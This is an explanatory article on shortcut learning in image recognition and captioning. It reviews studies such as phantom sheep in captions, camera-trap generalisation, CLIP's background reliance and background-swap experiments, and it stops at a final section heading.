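# Shortcut learning in image recognition and captioning: absent sheep, objects seen in noise, and what models learn instead of objects

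## What a shortcut is

Janelle Shane reported on her blog AI Weirdness (2018) that Microsoft's image-description service named sheep in photographs of green hills with no sheep in them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), made pictures that look like television static to people but that an image classifier labelled "lion" with near-certainty.

Both mistakes belong to the study of shortcut learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change in ways that should not matter. The intended feature is the property people want the model to use, such as the animal itself. The suspected shortcut in Shane's photographs is grass. Most photographs of sheep also show grass, so a model can do well at finding sheep by finding grass. This kind of link, which holds in the data but does not define the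 label, is called a spurious correlation. The mistake with static is harder to classify. Nguyen and colleagues called such pictures fooling images. A search procedure produces them so that a model labels them with high confidence, although people cannot recognise anything in them.

The systems in both reports are long out of date, but the problem remains. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) write in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that scaling models up has not solved it, and they cite large language models as the current example. The problem did not begin with neural networks, either. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) retell a colleague's story in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* about laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by slight differences in the colour of the walls, which was surprising because rats barely see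 colour. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

### From pixels to labels

An image classifier turns one list of numbers into another. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, three for each pixel. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's output and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The last layer produces one score for every label on a fixed list. AlexNet, the main network that Nguyen and colleagues tested, had learned 1,000 labels from 1.3 million photographs in a dataset called ImageNet. A function called softmax then turns the scores z into probabilities p:

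pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a classifier with three labels gives an image scores of 5 for sheep, 3 for dog and 1 for cat, the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer, here 86.7%, which need not match how often such answers are right. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so a classifier without a label for "none of these" must divide the full 100% among its labels even when the image is static. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. High confidence means that one label's score is well above the rest, which can happen without strong evidence that the object is there.

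A network's weights start at random, and training adjusts them. The network labels a training image, a loss function measures how far the output is from the correct label, and an optimiser changes the weights to reduce the loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If the network assigns 99% to "sheep" for a photograph of a sheep in a field, the loss is therefore the same whether the wool or the grass produced that probability.

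### From pixels to sentences

A captioner has to write a sentence, and for that it needs a second component. In the usual older design, as *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) describes it, an image encoder, typically a network with earlier training in object recognition, turns the picture into a vector of numbers. A language model takes this vector as input and writes the caption word by word. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, follows much the same plan on a larger scale, and *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes recent systems as having converged on it. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the plan in one line, which in slightly simpler notation is:

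p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

Here x is the image, q the question and a the answer. The encoder E turns each patch of the image into a vector. The projector P converts those vectors into the format the language model f uses for words. The model then processes the converted patches, followed by the embedded question emb(q), as if they were all text.

The error in a caption can therefore come from either the encoder or the language model. The encoder may produce vectors for bare turf that resemble those it produces for sheep. Or the encoder may convey the green hills correctly and the language model may add the sheep, because sentences about green hills often mention them. This tendency to choose words that usually go together, whatever the image shows, is called a language prior. Naming an object that is not in the image is called object hallucination in both cases, and the source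 of the error can't be identified from the caption alone. An early system from Microsoft Research, described in *Rich Image Captioning in the Wild* (2016), checked its captions with a separate model that estimated confidence in each one, and it had a fallback caption for difficult images.

Lee and colleagues measured how well a language model can answer questions about images without seeing them. They joined an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, and tested the pair on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images. The pair answered 56.8% of the questions correctly with the images and 42.3% without them, where random guessing would have given 12.2%. On a related benchmark, the images raised the accounting score from 36.7% to 56.7% but did not improve the art score. A model can therefore get much of its score on questions about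 images from the text alone. The proportions may differ in other models, because Lee and colleagues trained only the small projector between the encoder and the language model, while most current systems train the encoder and language model together.

### Four classes of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by narrowing down the set of all possible decision rules, or ways of assigning labels to images. In their toy example, a network must tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. Most rules are useless for this. For example, "call it a star if there is a white pixel" doesn't help because every picture contains white pixels.

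Only some rules give the right answers on the training images, and only some of those also pass an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test, which uses new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Researchers usually create this test by randomly splitting their images into a training part and a test part. The intended rule also passes an out-of-distribution test, where the data differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails the out-of-distribution test.

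In the toy problem's training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Moons were also smaller than stars. A network could tell them apart by shape, by counting white pixels, or by location. Geirhos and colleagues trained a plain three-layer network, in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before, and it easily sorted new pictures with the same arrangement. When they tested it on pictures in which location no longer indicated the object, its accuracy dropped to random guessing. The network had learned location, and if it had also learned something useful about shape, it should have kept some of its accuracy.

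A network of this type can easily learn to use location because it has a separate weight for each pixel position. Positive weights in two corners and negative weights in the other two are nearly enough. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image. The shortcuts open to a model therefore depend on its design as well as its data. In *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account of the same work in The Gradient, Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis stress that location and shape were both valid solutions given the training images. There was no reason to expect the network to use shape, though people expect it because they use shape themselves.

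### A thousand photographs

The sheep case has the same form. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show sheep. The sheep are on grass in 95 of those and indoors in the other 5. Of the 900 photographs without sheep, 45 show grass.

| | Grass | No grass |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 95 | 5 |
| No sheep | 45 | 855 |

The rule "grass means sheep" is right about the 95 photographs of sheep on grass and the 855 with neither grass nor sheep, a total of 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. Always answering "no sheep" is right 90% of the time, so the grass rule looks like a modest but real ability to recognise sheep. However, it is wrong about all 45 empty fields and all 5 indoor sheep.

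A fresh i.i.d. test will not expose the shortcut. Another 1,000 photographs from the same source will again include about 50 in which grass appears without sheep or sheep without grass, so the rule will still score about 95%, give or take a point or so. Testing on a million photographs would only measure that accuracy more precisely. A classifier using a quite different rule could also get the same score, for example by recognizing the animal itself but misclassifying 50 blurred photographs out of 1,000.

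Sorting the 50 mistakes by background would expose the shortcut, but only someone who already suspected the background would think to do it, and the evidence would then be the comparison between backgrounds, not the test score. Sorting fails completely when the correlation is perfect. If all 100 sheep had stood on grass and no other photograph had shown any grass, the grass rule and the intended rule would agree on every photograph the source could supply, leaving no mistakes to sort. The stars and moons were a case of this kind. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from the Technical University of Darmstadt, points out that a perfect correlation can still be spurious, contrary to an earlier definition that excluded such cases.

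A test that breaks the link does expose the rule. With 250 photographs of each of the four combinations in the table, the grass rule gets 500 of 1,000 right, which is no better than guessing. Researchers can also break the link within a single picture by making a counterfactual image, a copy with one thing changed, such as the object or the background. If the sheep is removed from the field and the model still answers "sheep", the field was enough to produce that answer.

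Researchers use other tools to find the pixels that led a model to a particular answer. An attribution map shows one method's estimate of how much each region of an image contributed to the model's output. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the model's confidence above a threshold when all other pixels are masked.

### Why it is not overfitting

Overfitting also makes a model look better than it is, but the ordinary check catches it. A rule that stored the 1,000 photographs with their labels and guessed at everything else would score 100% in training and collapse on the first i.i.d. test. A shortcut survives that test. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) puts this in terms of loss, comparing a shortcut solution with the solution that does best on the training distribution and a shifted one taken together:

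L_in(shortcut) ≈ L_in(best), but L_out(shortcut) ≫ L_out(best)

Adding more photographs of the same kind makes memorising harder but doesn't weaken the link between grass and sheep, so shortcuts need a different remedy. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcut opportunities. They also resist describing shortcuts as a failure to generalise. The grass rule generalises very well to every new field, though not in the way anyone wanted.

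### Intended by whom

Whether something counts as a shortcut depends on which solution is intended, and that can't be determined from the data. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". The Darmstadt survey gives the example of a bird dataset in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. With the same images and labels, the background is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the background is relevant and the bodies are spurious.

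Statisticians have a firmer definition of a spurious correlation as one that is not causal, because it arose by chance or a third factor drives both variables. Few machine learning researchers use it. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (2024, published in *Big Data & Society* in 2026), Bell and Wang analysed 287 papers and found 12 that used a causal definition. In 126 papers, a correlation counted as spurious because it would not hold on new data, in 104 because it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 because it was harmful and in 53 because a person would not use it. Many papers combined these grounds, which can conflict because people use context too. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark paper, therefore counts a background cue as harmful only when the cue alone is enough to trigger the label with no object in the picture. By that standard, reporting sheep in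 an empty field is stronger evidence of a harmful shortcut than missing sheep indoors.

Li and colleagues, who say the field still has no agreed formal definition, offer one that does not mention intention. It compares two features, say grass and sheep, over pairs of images. For pairs that differ in grass but agree on sheep, let S_grass be the average of a simple difference: 1 if the model gives both images the same label and 0 if not, minus 1 if their true labels are the same and 0 if not. Let S_sheep be the same average over pairs that differ in sheep but agree on grass. Then:

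shortcut bias = (S_sheep − S_grass) / 2

For the rule "grass means sheep", S_grass is 0 − 1 = −1 and S_sheep is 1 − 0 = 1, so the bias is 1, the highest possible value. For a rule based on the animal, both averages are 0 and so is the bias. The measure is clean, but it still depends on intention, because somebody had to choose the "true labels" and think of grass as a possible shortcut.

The choice of definition matters most for cues that people cannot see. A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label in the dataset but that a change too small for people to notice can reverse. Such a pattern may work well on every i.i.d. test. Whether it is a shortcut depends on whether the model is meant to be accurate on ordinary photographs, to resist tampering, or to use reasons a person would recognise. Fooling images are even harder to judge, because Geirhos and colleagues require a good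 out-of-distribution test to have a well-defined intended solution, and they give white noise as an example that lacks one. None of AlexNet's 1,000 labels is correct for a picture of static, so when the model answers "lion", people object mostly to its confidence.

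## Absent sheep, missed cows and animals in unfamiliar places

Janelle Shane's post about the sheep appeared on AI Weirdness as "Do neural nets dream of electric sheep?" and again in Nautilus in March 2018 as *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep*. She tested Microsoft Azure's computer vision service. She zoomed in on one of the empty green landscapes and inspected every speck without finding any sheep. In another case, she knew there were sheep nearby, but none were in the picture. The service also tagged that picture "rainbow", which she attributed to the wet weather. She reported that it named sheep for every landscape of this type she tried, and concluded that it had learned the word as meaning "a sort of treeless grassiness".

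The post also describes how real sheep were mislabeled in unusual places. Sheep indoors were labeled as cats, and sheep on leashes or in someone's arms were labeled as dogs. Sheep in water could be labeled as birds or even polar bears. Sheep painted orange were labeled as flowers, and goats in trees were labeled as birds or giraffes. Shane collected examples like these in a Twitter thread, mostly using a different system, NeuralTalk2.

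In the earlier table of a thousand photographs, the rule "grass means sheep" went wrong on both empty fields and indoor sheep. If one system made both mistakes, that would be good evidence that it used something like this rule. Shane's examples are weaker evidence because they mostly show Azure making one mistake and NeuralTalk2 making the other. The indoor examples also don't quite fit the rule, since a system that used only the background would have no basis for reporting any animal in a kitchen. Shane guesses that the networks combine fur with kitchen shapes and arrive at "cat", which would mean that they use the animal's texture, and use the room to determine which animal to name.

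Reports like these also lack most of what an experiment needs. Shane does not say how many landscapes she tried, so "every time" could mean five or fifty. She had no comparison pictures, such as a golf course, a brown hillside or the same hills under snow. Without them, nobody can tell whether the service reacted to the grass, the shape of the hills, the grey light or a few pale rocks that look like distant sheep. The word "sheep" could also have come from the captioner's language prior. Shane had no access to the training data and assumed that many training pictures of such hills contained sheep. To explain Azure's tendency to report giraffes everywhere, she cites a rumour that the original dataset had too many of them.

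The empty landscapes are stronger evidence of shortcut learning than the indoor examples, because a system can miss a sheep for many reasons, including a bad photograph.

### Three photographs of cows

The cow on a beach is another standard example of a model depending on context. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates it with three photographs tagged by Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service. The paper lists the five highest-confidence labels for each photograph, and the table sorts these labels by what they describe.

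| Photograph | Animal | Setting | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a pasture | cow 0.99, mammal 0.98 | grass 0.99, pasture 0.99 | no person 0.98 |
| Cow by the sea | none | beach 0.97, seashore 0.97, outdoors 0.97, water 0.98 | no person 0.99 |
| Cow by the sea, another photograph | mammal 0.96 | beach 0.94, water 0.94 | two 0.94, no person 0.97 |

The confidences for each photograph add up to far more than 100%, so Clarifai was not dividing a fixed total among its labels the way a softmax classifier does. A high confidence for "beach" therefore did not lower the confidence for "cow", though it could push "cow" off a list of five. The lowest of the five confidences for the first seaside picture was 0.97, so Clarifai may have given "cow" 0.96 without it appearing on the list. Clarifai did find a mammal in the other seaside picture.

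These are also three separate photographs, so the cows may differ in size, angle and lighting as well as in what they are standing on. Beery and colleagues use the figure only to introduce the subject, and they call the claim it supports anecdotal. Their measurements concern other animals and a different kind of picture, which people who retell the cow story often leave out.

### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

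The measurements come from camera traps, which biologists fix in one spot and which take a picture when heat or movement triggers them. The background hardly changes between pictures, and no photographer chooses the angle or waits for good light. Beery and colleagues started with a collection of 243,187 images from 140 locations and randomly picked 20 locations, which gave them 57,868 images. They sorted the animals into 15 classes, some single species, such as coyotes, and others broader groups, such as birds. They kept to one region so that the same animals would appear throughout and the test would measure the effect of new places, not new species.

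The training images came from ten of the locations and were all taken on even-numbered days. One test set contained images from the same ten locations on odd-numbered days, and another contained images from nine other locations. The remaining location was used for tuning. The classifier was Inception-v3, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. Beery and colleagues measured top-1 error, the share of images for which the highest-scoring label is wrong, first on full images and then on rectangular crops around each animal. They trained a separate classifier for the crops.

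| | Error at familiar places | Error at new places | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 points | 2.2 |
| Crops of the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 points | 2.4 |

With full images, the error more than doubled when the camera was somewhere new. The background could plausibly explain this, because each location had its own mix of species. If one camera photographs mostly raccoons, a network that recognises the fallen log in front of that camera can answer "raccoon" and usually be right. At a new location without the log, the network has to rely on the animal itself. Testing on other days at the same location would not reveal the network's reliance on the log, because the log would still be there.

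Cutting away the surroundings halved the gap between the two error rates in percentage points, but the network still made 2.4 times as many errors at new places as at familiar ones. Some grass or rock remains in the corners of a crop, so background may account for part of the remaining gap, but probably not all of it, since most of the scene is gone. The animals also look different from one camera to another. Some cameras light the scene with infrared and others with a white flash, and animals pass at different distances and angles. Two of the network's mistakes can be explained without a misleading background. In one crop from a new location, it labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84. In another sequence, it mistook a bobcat for a domestic cat in all three pictures.

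The halving of the gap is also hard to interpret. Cropping reduced the error at familiar places from 19% to 8%, even though the background there should, if anything, have helped the network. The error probably fell because cropping also enlarges the animal. The network shrinks every input to 299 by 299 pixels, and a distant coyote in a full image takes up very few of them. The narrowing of the gap by about 10 points therefore does not measure the effect of the background alone.

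Beery and colleagues thought the mix of species probably did not cause the drop, because it was similar overall in the two test sets. Adding more pictures from the same ten places raised accuracy on crops from new places only slightly, from 80.6% with a quarter of the available images to 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Judging by the trend across species, the network needed about 500 training examples of an animal to reach a given error rate at familiar places and about 10,000 to reach the same rate at new ones.

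Finding an animal transferred to new places much better than naming it. Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, which draw a box around each animal without identifying it. The detectors' average precision, a score that rises as they find more of the animals with fewer false alarms, was about 77% at familiar places and 71% at new ones. Using the most confident result from a whole sequence of pictures raised the score to about 85% at both.

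### Polar bears on grass

Camera-trap studies compare one place with another, but *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares backgrounds directly, using photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. It tests CLIP, a family of models that learn from pairs of images and captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained to produce similar vectors for matching pairs. To classify a photograph, researchers write "A photo of" followed by each possible label and choose the label whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP can do it without training on a labelled set for the task.

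Wang and colleagues collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal and discarded those in which the animal was unclear, largely hidden or too small. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, with categories such as snow, grass, water, sky and human, then ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each of these animals, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal.

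The model that did the sorting was 97.6% accurate on polar bears on snow and 70.9% on polar bears on grass. Its accuracy on vultures was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Over the whole dataset, its accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy group to 37.0% on the hard group. These drops exaggerate the effect because Wang and colleagues chose the groups by this model's own mistakes. Even if backgrounds made no difference, the best and worst of several groups would differ somewhat by chance. Results from other models are more informative, and every CLIP model they tried did worse on the hard group. The table shows some of these models, along with a network trained only on ImageNet. B, L and bigG are model sizes in increasing order, and the last column is the hard group's error rate divided by the easy group's.

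| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| ConvNext-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.7 |

Larger models lost fewer points, as did models trained on strictly filtered data such as DataComp1B. Adding more unfiltered data helped much less. When the training set grew about fivefold, from LAION400M to LAION2B, the L/14 model's drop shrank from 17.6 to 16.0 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better data help against these shortcuts, but that more data alone does not reliably help.

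The error ratios are less encouraging. The largest model in the table makes about half as many errors as the smallest on both groups, but the change of background still nearly doubles its errors. It may be better at recognising animals in general while depending on the background just as much in relative terms. However, Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis using effective robustness, a measure that accounts for a model's general accuracy, and report that their findings hold. *From What to How* (2025) supports their finding on size with a different test, in which larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling true examples of a class from pictures containing only a misleading cue.

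Wang and colleagues were surprised that ImageNet models lost fewer points than CLIP models, since earlier tests had suggested that CLIP was more robust. The result probably arose partly because a CLIP model picked out the hard photographs, so they are ones that CLIP models find hard. Such rankings depend a good deal on which model's mistakes were used to build the test. In *From What to How*, where the misleading pictures came partly from a collection of known dataset artefacts, CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers.

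### Is the hard group just harder?

An uncommon background often comes with other changes. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, and a vulture in a tree usually has them folded. A dung beetle on someone's hand is likely to be photographed from closer up than one on the ground. All the models in the table, including the one trained without web captions, did worse on the hard group, as one would expect if those photographs were harder for reasons unrelated to the background.

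*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing the background. The researchers used a segmentation model to outline the objects in each CounterAnimal photograph, replaced everything outside the animal with grey, and cropped the result. If the background caused the whole drop, the two groups should then have been equally easy. For a large CLIP model, the gap shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained. The procedure used the correct label to decide which outline was the animal, which might have helped the model, but the gap was almost the same, 8.8 points, when the outline was chosen without the label. The researchers also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the outline as an extra input. Its gap only shrank from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but this result is less useful because AlphaCLIP still receives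 the background.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reached a similar conclusion by examining the mistakes one at a time. Their method divides an image into regions that CLIP represents in a similar way, blocks one region at a time, and records how much the match between image and label falls, which gives an attribution map for each wrong answer. They counted a mistake as background-driven if the map fell mainly outside the animal. CLIP got 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, but the share of errors driven by the background was nearly the same in both groups, at 6.23% and 7.26%. About 60% of the errors on CounterAnimal were confusions between animals that look alike, such as a jaguar that CLIP called a cheetah. Agarwal and colleagues point to pose as another cause, for example in the flamingos.

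Their count probably understates the role of the background. When a model scores two similar animals almost equally, the scenery can decide which label it gives, even if the map lies mostly on the animal. If CLIP labelled a polar bear on grass a brown bear, the error would look like a confusion between similar species even if the grass caused it. A count of errors also misses correct answers that depend on the background, such as Agarwal and colleagues' example of a water ouzel, a bird that CLIP identified from the surrounding water. Rubinstein and colleagues provide better evidence, because they replaced the scenery with grey backgrounds and measured the effect. On their figures, the background accounts for a bit over 6 of the 15 points, much less than CounterAnimal's headline drops suggest.

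### New places in 2026

The drop in accuracy at new places has become smaller since Beery and colleagues' 2018 experiment, but it has not disappeared. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) trained newer models on crops from the same twenty-camera dataset. The best, WildCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to camera traps, scored 91.7% at familiar places and 84.5% at new ones. Inception-v3's error rates on crops in 2018 correspond to accuracies of 91.9% and 80.4%. Accuracy has therefore improved at new places and stayed about the same at familiar ones. The comparison is approximate because Santamaria and colleagues filtered the images with an automatic detector, which may have removed some of the hardest ones.

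In the same paper, a CLIP model with a small trained add-on, called an adapter, scored 84.8% on camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti, where it had trained, and 16.2% on American pictures from Beery and colleagues' new locations. This drop doesn't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar background, because the species also differ and the pictures are cropped, which removes most of the scenery. CLIP without the adapter scored 34.7% on the same American pictures, so training on African animals had made the model worse at recognising American ones. Santamaria and colleagues' own system, which combines the image with a written description of it from a vision-language model, scored 40.0%.

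A model can also do very well in one new place and badly in the next. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2, a model for identifying living things, at 546 camera traps without training it on pictures from those sites. They gave it the set of species that occur at each site. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 of the cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162. They say that predicting which sites will go well is still an open problem.

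Jeon and colleagues also found that the scene at a single camera doesn't stay the same, because plants grow, seasons change and animals move in or out. Beery and colleagues had noticed this in 2018, and they alternated training and test days partly to keep it from affecting their results. Jeon and colleagues studied it directly by training the model on everything a camera had recorded so far and testing it on the following period. For 20 cameras, this plain form of training lowered the average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%, even though the cameras had not moved. The researchers blame the changes in background and species, together with the small and lopsided samples that a single camera collects. A more careful training method raised the average to 82.2%.

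The best recent results at new sites come from models built for one region. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) adapted DeepFaune, a French classifier of European wildlife, to 28 British classes. He tested it on 20,212 photographs from a citizen-science project, after removing every sequence that overlapped with his training archive. His two versions classified 88.8% and 90.6% of the images correctly, including empty ones. When he judged all the models by DeepFaune's coarser labels, the latest version of DeepFaune scored 91.4%. On a stricter subset, limited to contributors with no pictures in the training archive, all three models scored about 90%. In an earlier study by Schneider and colleagues, which Fergus cites, the best network scored 95.6% at its training locations but only 68.7% at unseen ones.

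Part of the progress comes from splitting the task in two, as Beery and colleagues' results already suggested. In most current systems, a general detector first draws a box around the animal, and a separate classifier then names what is inside. Fergus explains that the ability to find animals transfers between regions much more easily than the ability to name them. He cites a large comparison in which classifying crops instead of whole images improved the average score across species by around 25%. Cropping removes most of the scenery that the classifier might otherwise learn from.

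Developers still do not trust tests on cameras used in training. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector for British mammals, cautions that such models tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals, and that the detector's strong scores do not show it will work at a new site. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), which describes a system for sending alerts from camera traps, calls for tests at unseen sites before anyone relies on a model in the field.

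### What an unedited photograph can isolate

For a biologist choosing a model, the cause of the errors may not matter much. A model that is wrong about 41% of the pictures from a new camera is a poor choice whether the reason is the log, the flash or the angle. Ordinary photographs are useful for measuring this kind of failure because they contain the changes that occur in use, in their natural proportions, but they are much less useful for separating the effects of those changes.

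Tests of CLIP help separate the effect of learned backgrounds from differences in how hard the pictures are. Without extra training, CLIP had learned nothing in particular about Beery and colleagues' twenty locations, so its scores should depend little on which of them were used to train other models. In Santamaria and colleagues' tests, though, it scored 39.1% on pictures from the ten training locations and 34.7% on pictures from the nine new ones, so the new locations must be harder for some reason unrelated to the backgrounds a model has learned. When Santamaria and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of CLIP with pictures from the ten locations, it scored 78.1% and 67.2%, a gap of about 11 points. If 4 or 5 of those points reflect harder pictures, the other 6 or so come from learned backgrounds and everything else specific to the training cameras. This estimate is rough, since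 a point doesn't mean the same thing at 35% accuracy as at 70%, but it again suggests that training on particular places explains only part of the gap.

Camera traps also sometimes produce a nearly counterfactual image. They take several pictures about a second apart, and if the animal walks out of view before the last one, that picture shows the same log in the same light, with almost nothing changed except the animal. If a classifier still labels it "raccoon", the place alone is enough to produce that label. This is a much better version of Shane's test on the empty hills. Photographs of the same animal in the same pose against a different background rarely occur naturally, so researchers have to make them by editing.

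## Experiments that swap the background or the texture

Suppose a researcher cuts a duck out of a photograph of a lake and pastes it onto a photograph of a street. The duck's pixels stay the same, so if a classifier's answer changes, the edit must have caused it. But besides replacing the background, the edit leaves a cut edge around the duck, and the lighting and scale may no longer match. A classifier that has learned only from ordinary photographs could fail for any of these reasons.

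Pasting the same duck onto a different lake helps to separate them. This picture has the same kind of cut edge, but the background suits a duck. If A is the classifier's accuracy over many such pictures, the total drop splits into two parts:

A(original) − A(street) = [A(original) − A(other lake)] + [A(other lake) − A(street)]

The first bracket mostly measures the damage from cutting and pasting, and the second mostly measures the effect of the wrong background.

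### Objects on borrowed backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues ran this comparison on ImageNet. They grouped some of its labels into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They kept only photographs in which ImageNet's annotators had drawn a single box around the object. They then used an algorithm called GrabCut to estimate which pixels in the box belonged to the object. For the test set, they also removed bad cut-outs by hand, including those that still contained much of the original background.

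To remove an object from its background, the researchers deleted the whole box around it and filled the hole with copies of a strip of scenery from outside the box. They chose this crude method over a neural network because a network might fill a hole in a flower with an insect, which would put a clue back into the picture.

The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, on each version of the test images. It learned the nine classes from unedited photographs. Random guessing would score 11.1%.

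| What the picture shows | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 89.9% |
| Object on black | 84.1% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from the next class in the list | 71.2% |
| Background, with the object's silhouette in black | 55.8% |
| Background, with the hole filled with scenery | 43.6% |
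| Background, with the whole box in black | 34.0% |

The network labelled 43.6% of the filled backgrounds correctly, although they contained no object. Not all of this accuracy came from the scenery. Another network, trained only on objects against black, scored about 23% on the same pictures, probably because the size of the filled area reveals the size of the object. The black silhouettes reveal even more, since they show the object's shape.

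Xiao and colleagues define the "BG-gap" as the accuracy on same-class backgrounds minus the accuracy on random-class backgrounds, which here is 14.3 points. Both kinds of picture contain cut edges and repeated strips, so the effects of these flaws should largely cancel out. Accuracy fell by 20.7 points in total between the original photographs and the random-class backgrounds, and the other 6.4 points of that drop were already present with same-class backgrounds.

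A ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet labels showed the opposite proportions. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 82.3% on same-class backgrounds and to 76.3% on random ones. Only 6.0 points of the total 19.9-point drop depended on the class of the background. Without the same-class pictures, the two networks would have seemed to depend on the background about equally.

The control has two flaws that make the gap too small. The vehicle class covers 42 ImageNet labels, so a same-class background may suit a very different vehicle. About one in nine random-class backgrounds also comes from the right class by chance. Taking the background from the next class in the list avoids these chance matches and raises the first network's gap from 14.3 to 18.7 points.

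Xiao and colleagues trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds, so that the background was no clue to the object's class. It scored 71.5% on random backgrounds and 71.3% on same-class ones. The disappearance of the gap suggests that random backgrounds are not harder in themselves, for example because they hide the object better. On unedited photographs the network scored 73.2%, compared with 86.0% for a network trained on the same number of unedited photographs.

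They also estimate that a network trained on the original photographs needs the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. Unlike the previous figure, this one includes the damage from editing, because it comes from comparing the originals with random-background versions. For that network, more than a third of the drop in accuracy between the two versions had already occurred on same-class backgrounds.

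### The worst background

The study's most quoted number is 87.5%, the share of objects for which Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier answer with the background's class. This is a worst-case result, found by searching through many backgrounds. With a random background, the ResNet-50 in the table was still right three times out of four.

Some backgrounds misled the network much more than others. One background from an insect photograph made it answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects. The scene may be especially typical of insect photographs, or the repeated strip of scenery could form a pattern that the network classifies as an insect. The BG-gap can't distinguish these explanations because it averages over all backgrounds, while the search selects the most extreme ones. Misleading backgrounds were rare in unedited photographs. Only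 about 3% of the images were misclassified with their own background but classified correctly with a random one.

### Did better classifiers rely on the background less?

Xiao and colleagues conclude that more accurate classifiers extract more information from the background but are less easily misled by it. Among five networks trained on ImageNet, the BG-gap was 13.6 points for the least accurate and 7.8 for the most accurate. Among five trained on the nine classes, the corresponding gaps were 22.0 and 13.0 points. The more accurate networks also tended to score higher on backgrounds alone.

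The results look less favourable when the increase in errors is measured as a ratio, as they did for the CLIP models tested on polar bears and vultures. Moving from same-class to random backgrounds multiplied the errors of the weakest ImageNet network by 1.4 and those of the strongest by 1.5. For the networks trained on nine classes, the factor rose from 1.9 to 2.4.

The training data seemed to matter more than the network's design. A ResNet-50 had a gap of 14.3 points when trained on nine classes and 6.0 when trained on ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues tested two possible explanations but left the question open. Training on finer labels narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

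More recently, *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) added controls by placing cut-out objects on plain black, plain white and random noise with a natural photograph's balance of coarse and fine detail. Three neutral backgrounds are better than one because a neutral background can also cause errors. In the table above, objects on black were harder to classify than objects on a background taken from another image of the same class.

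### An elephant in the living room

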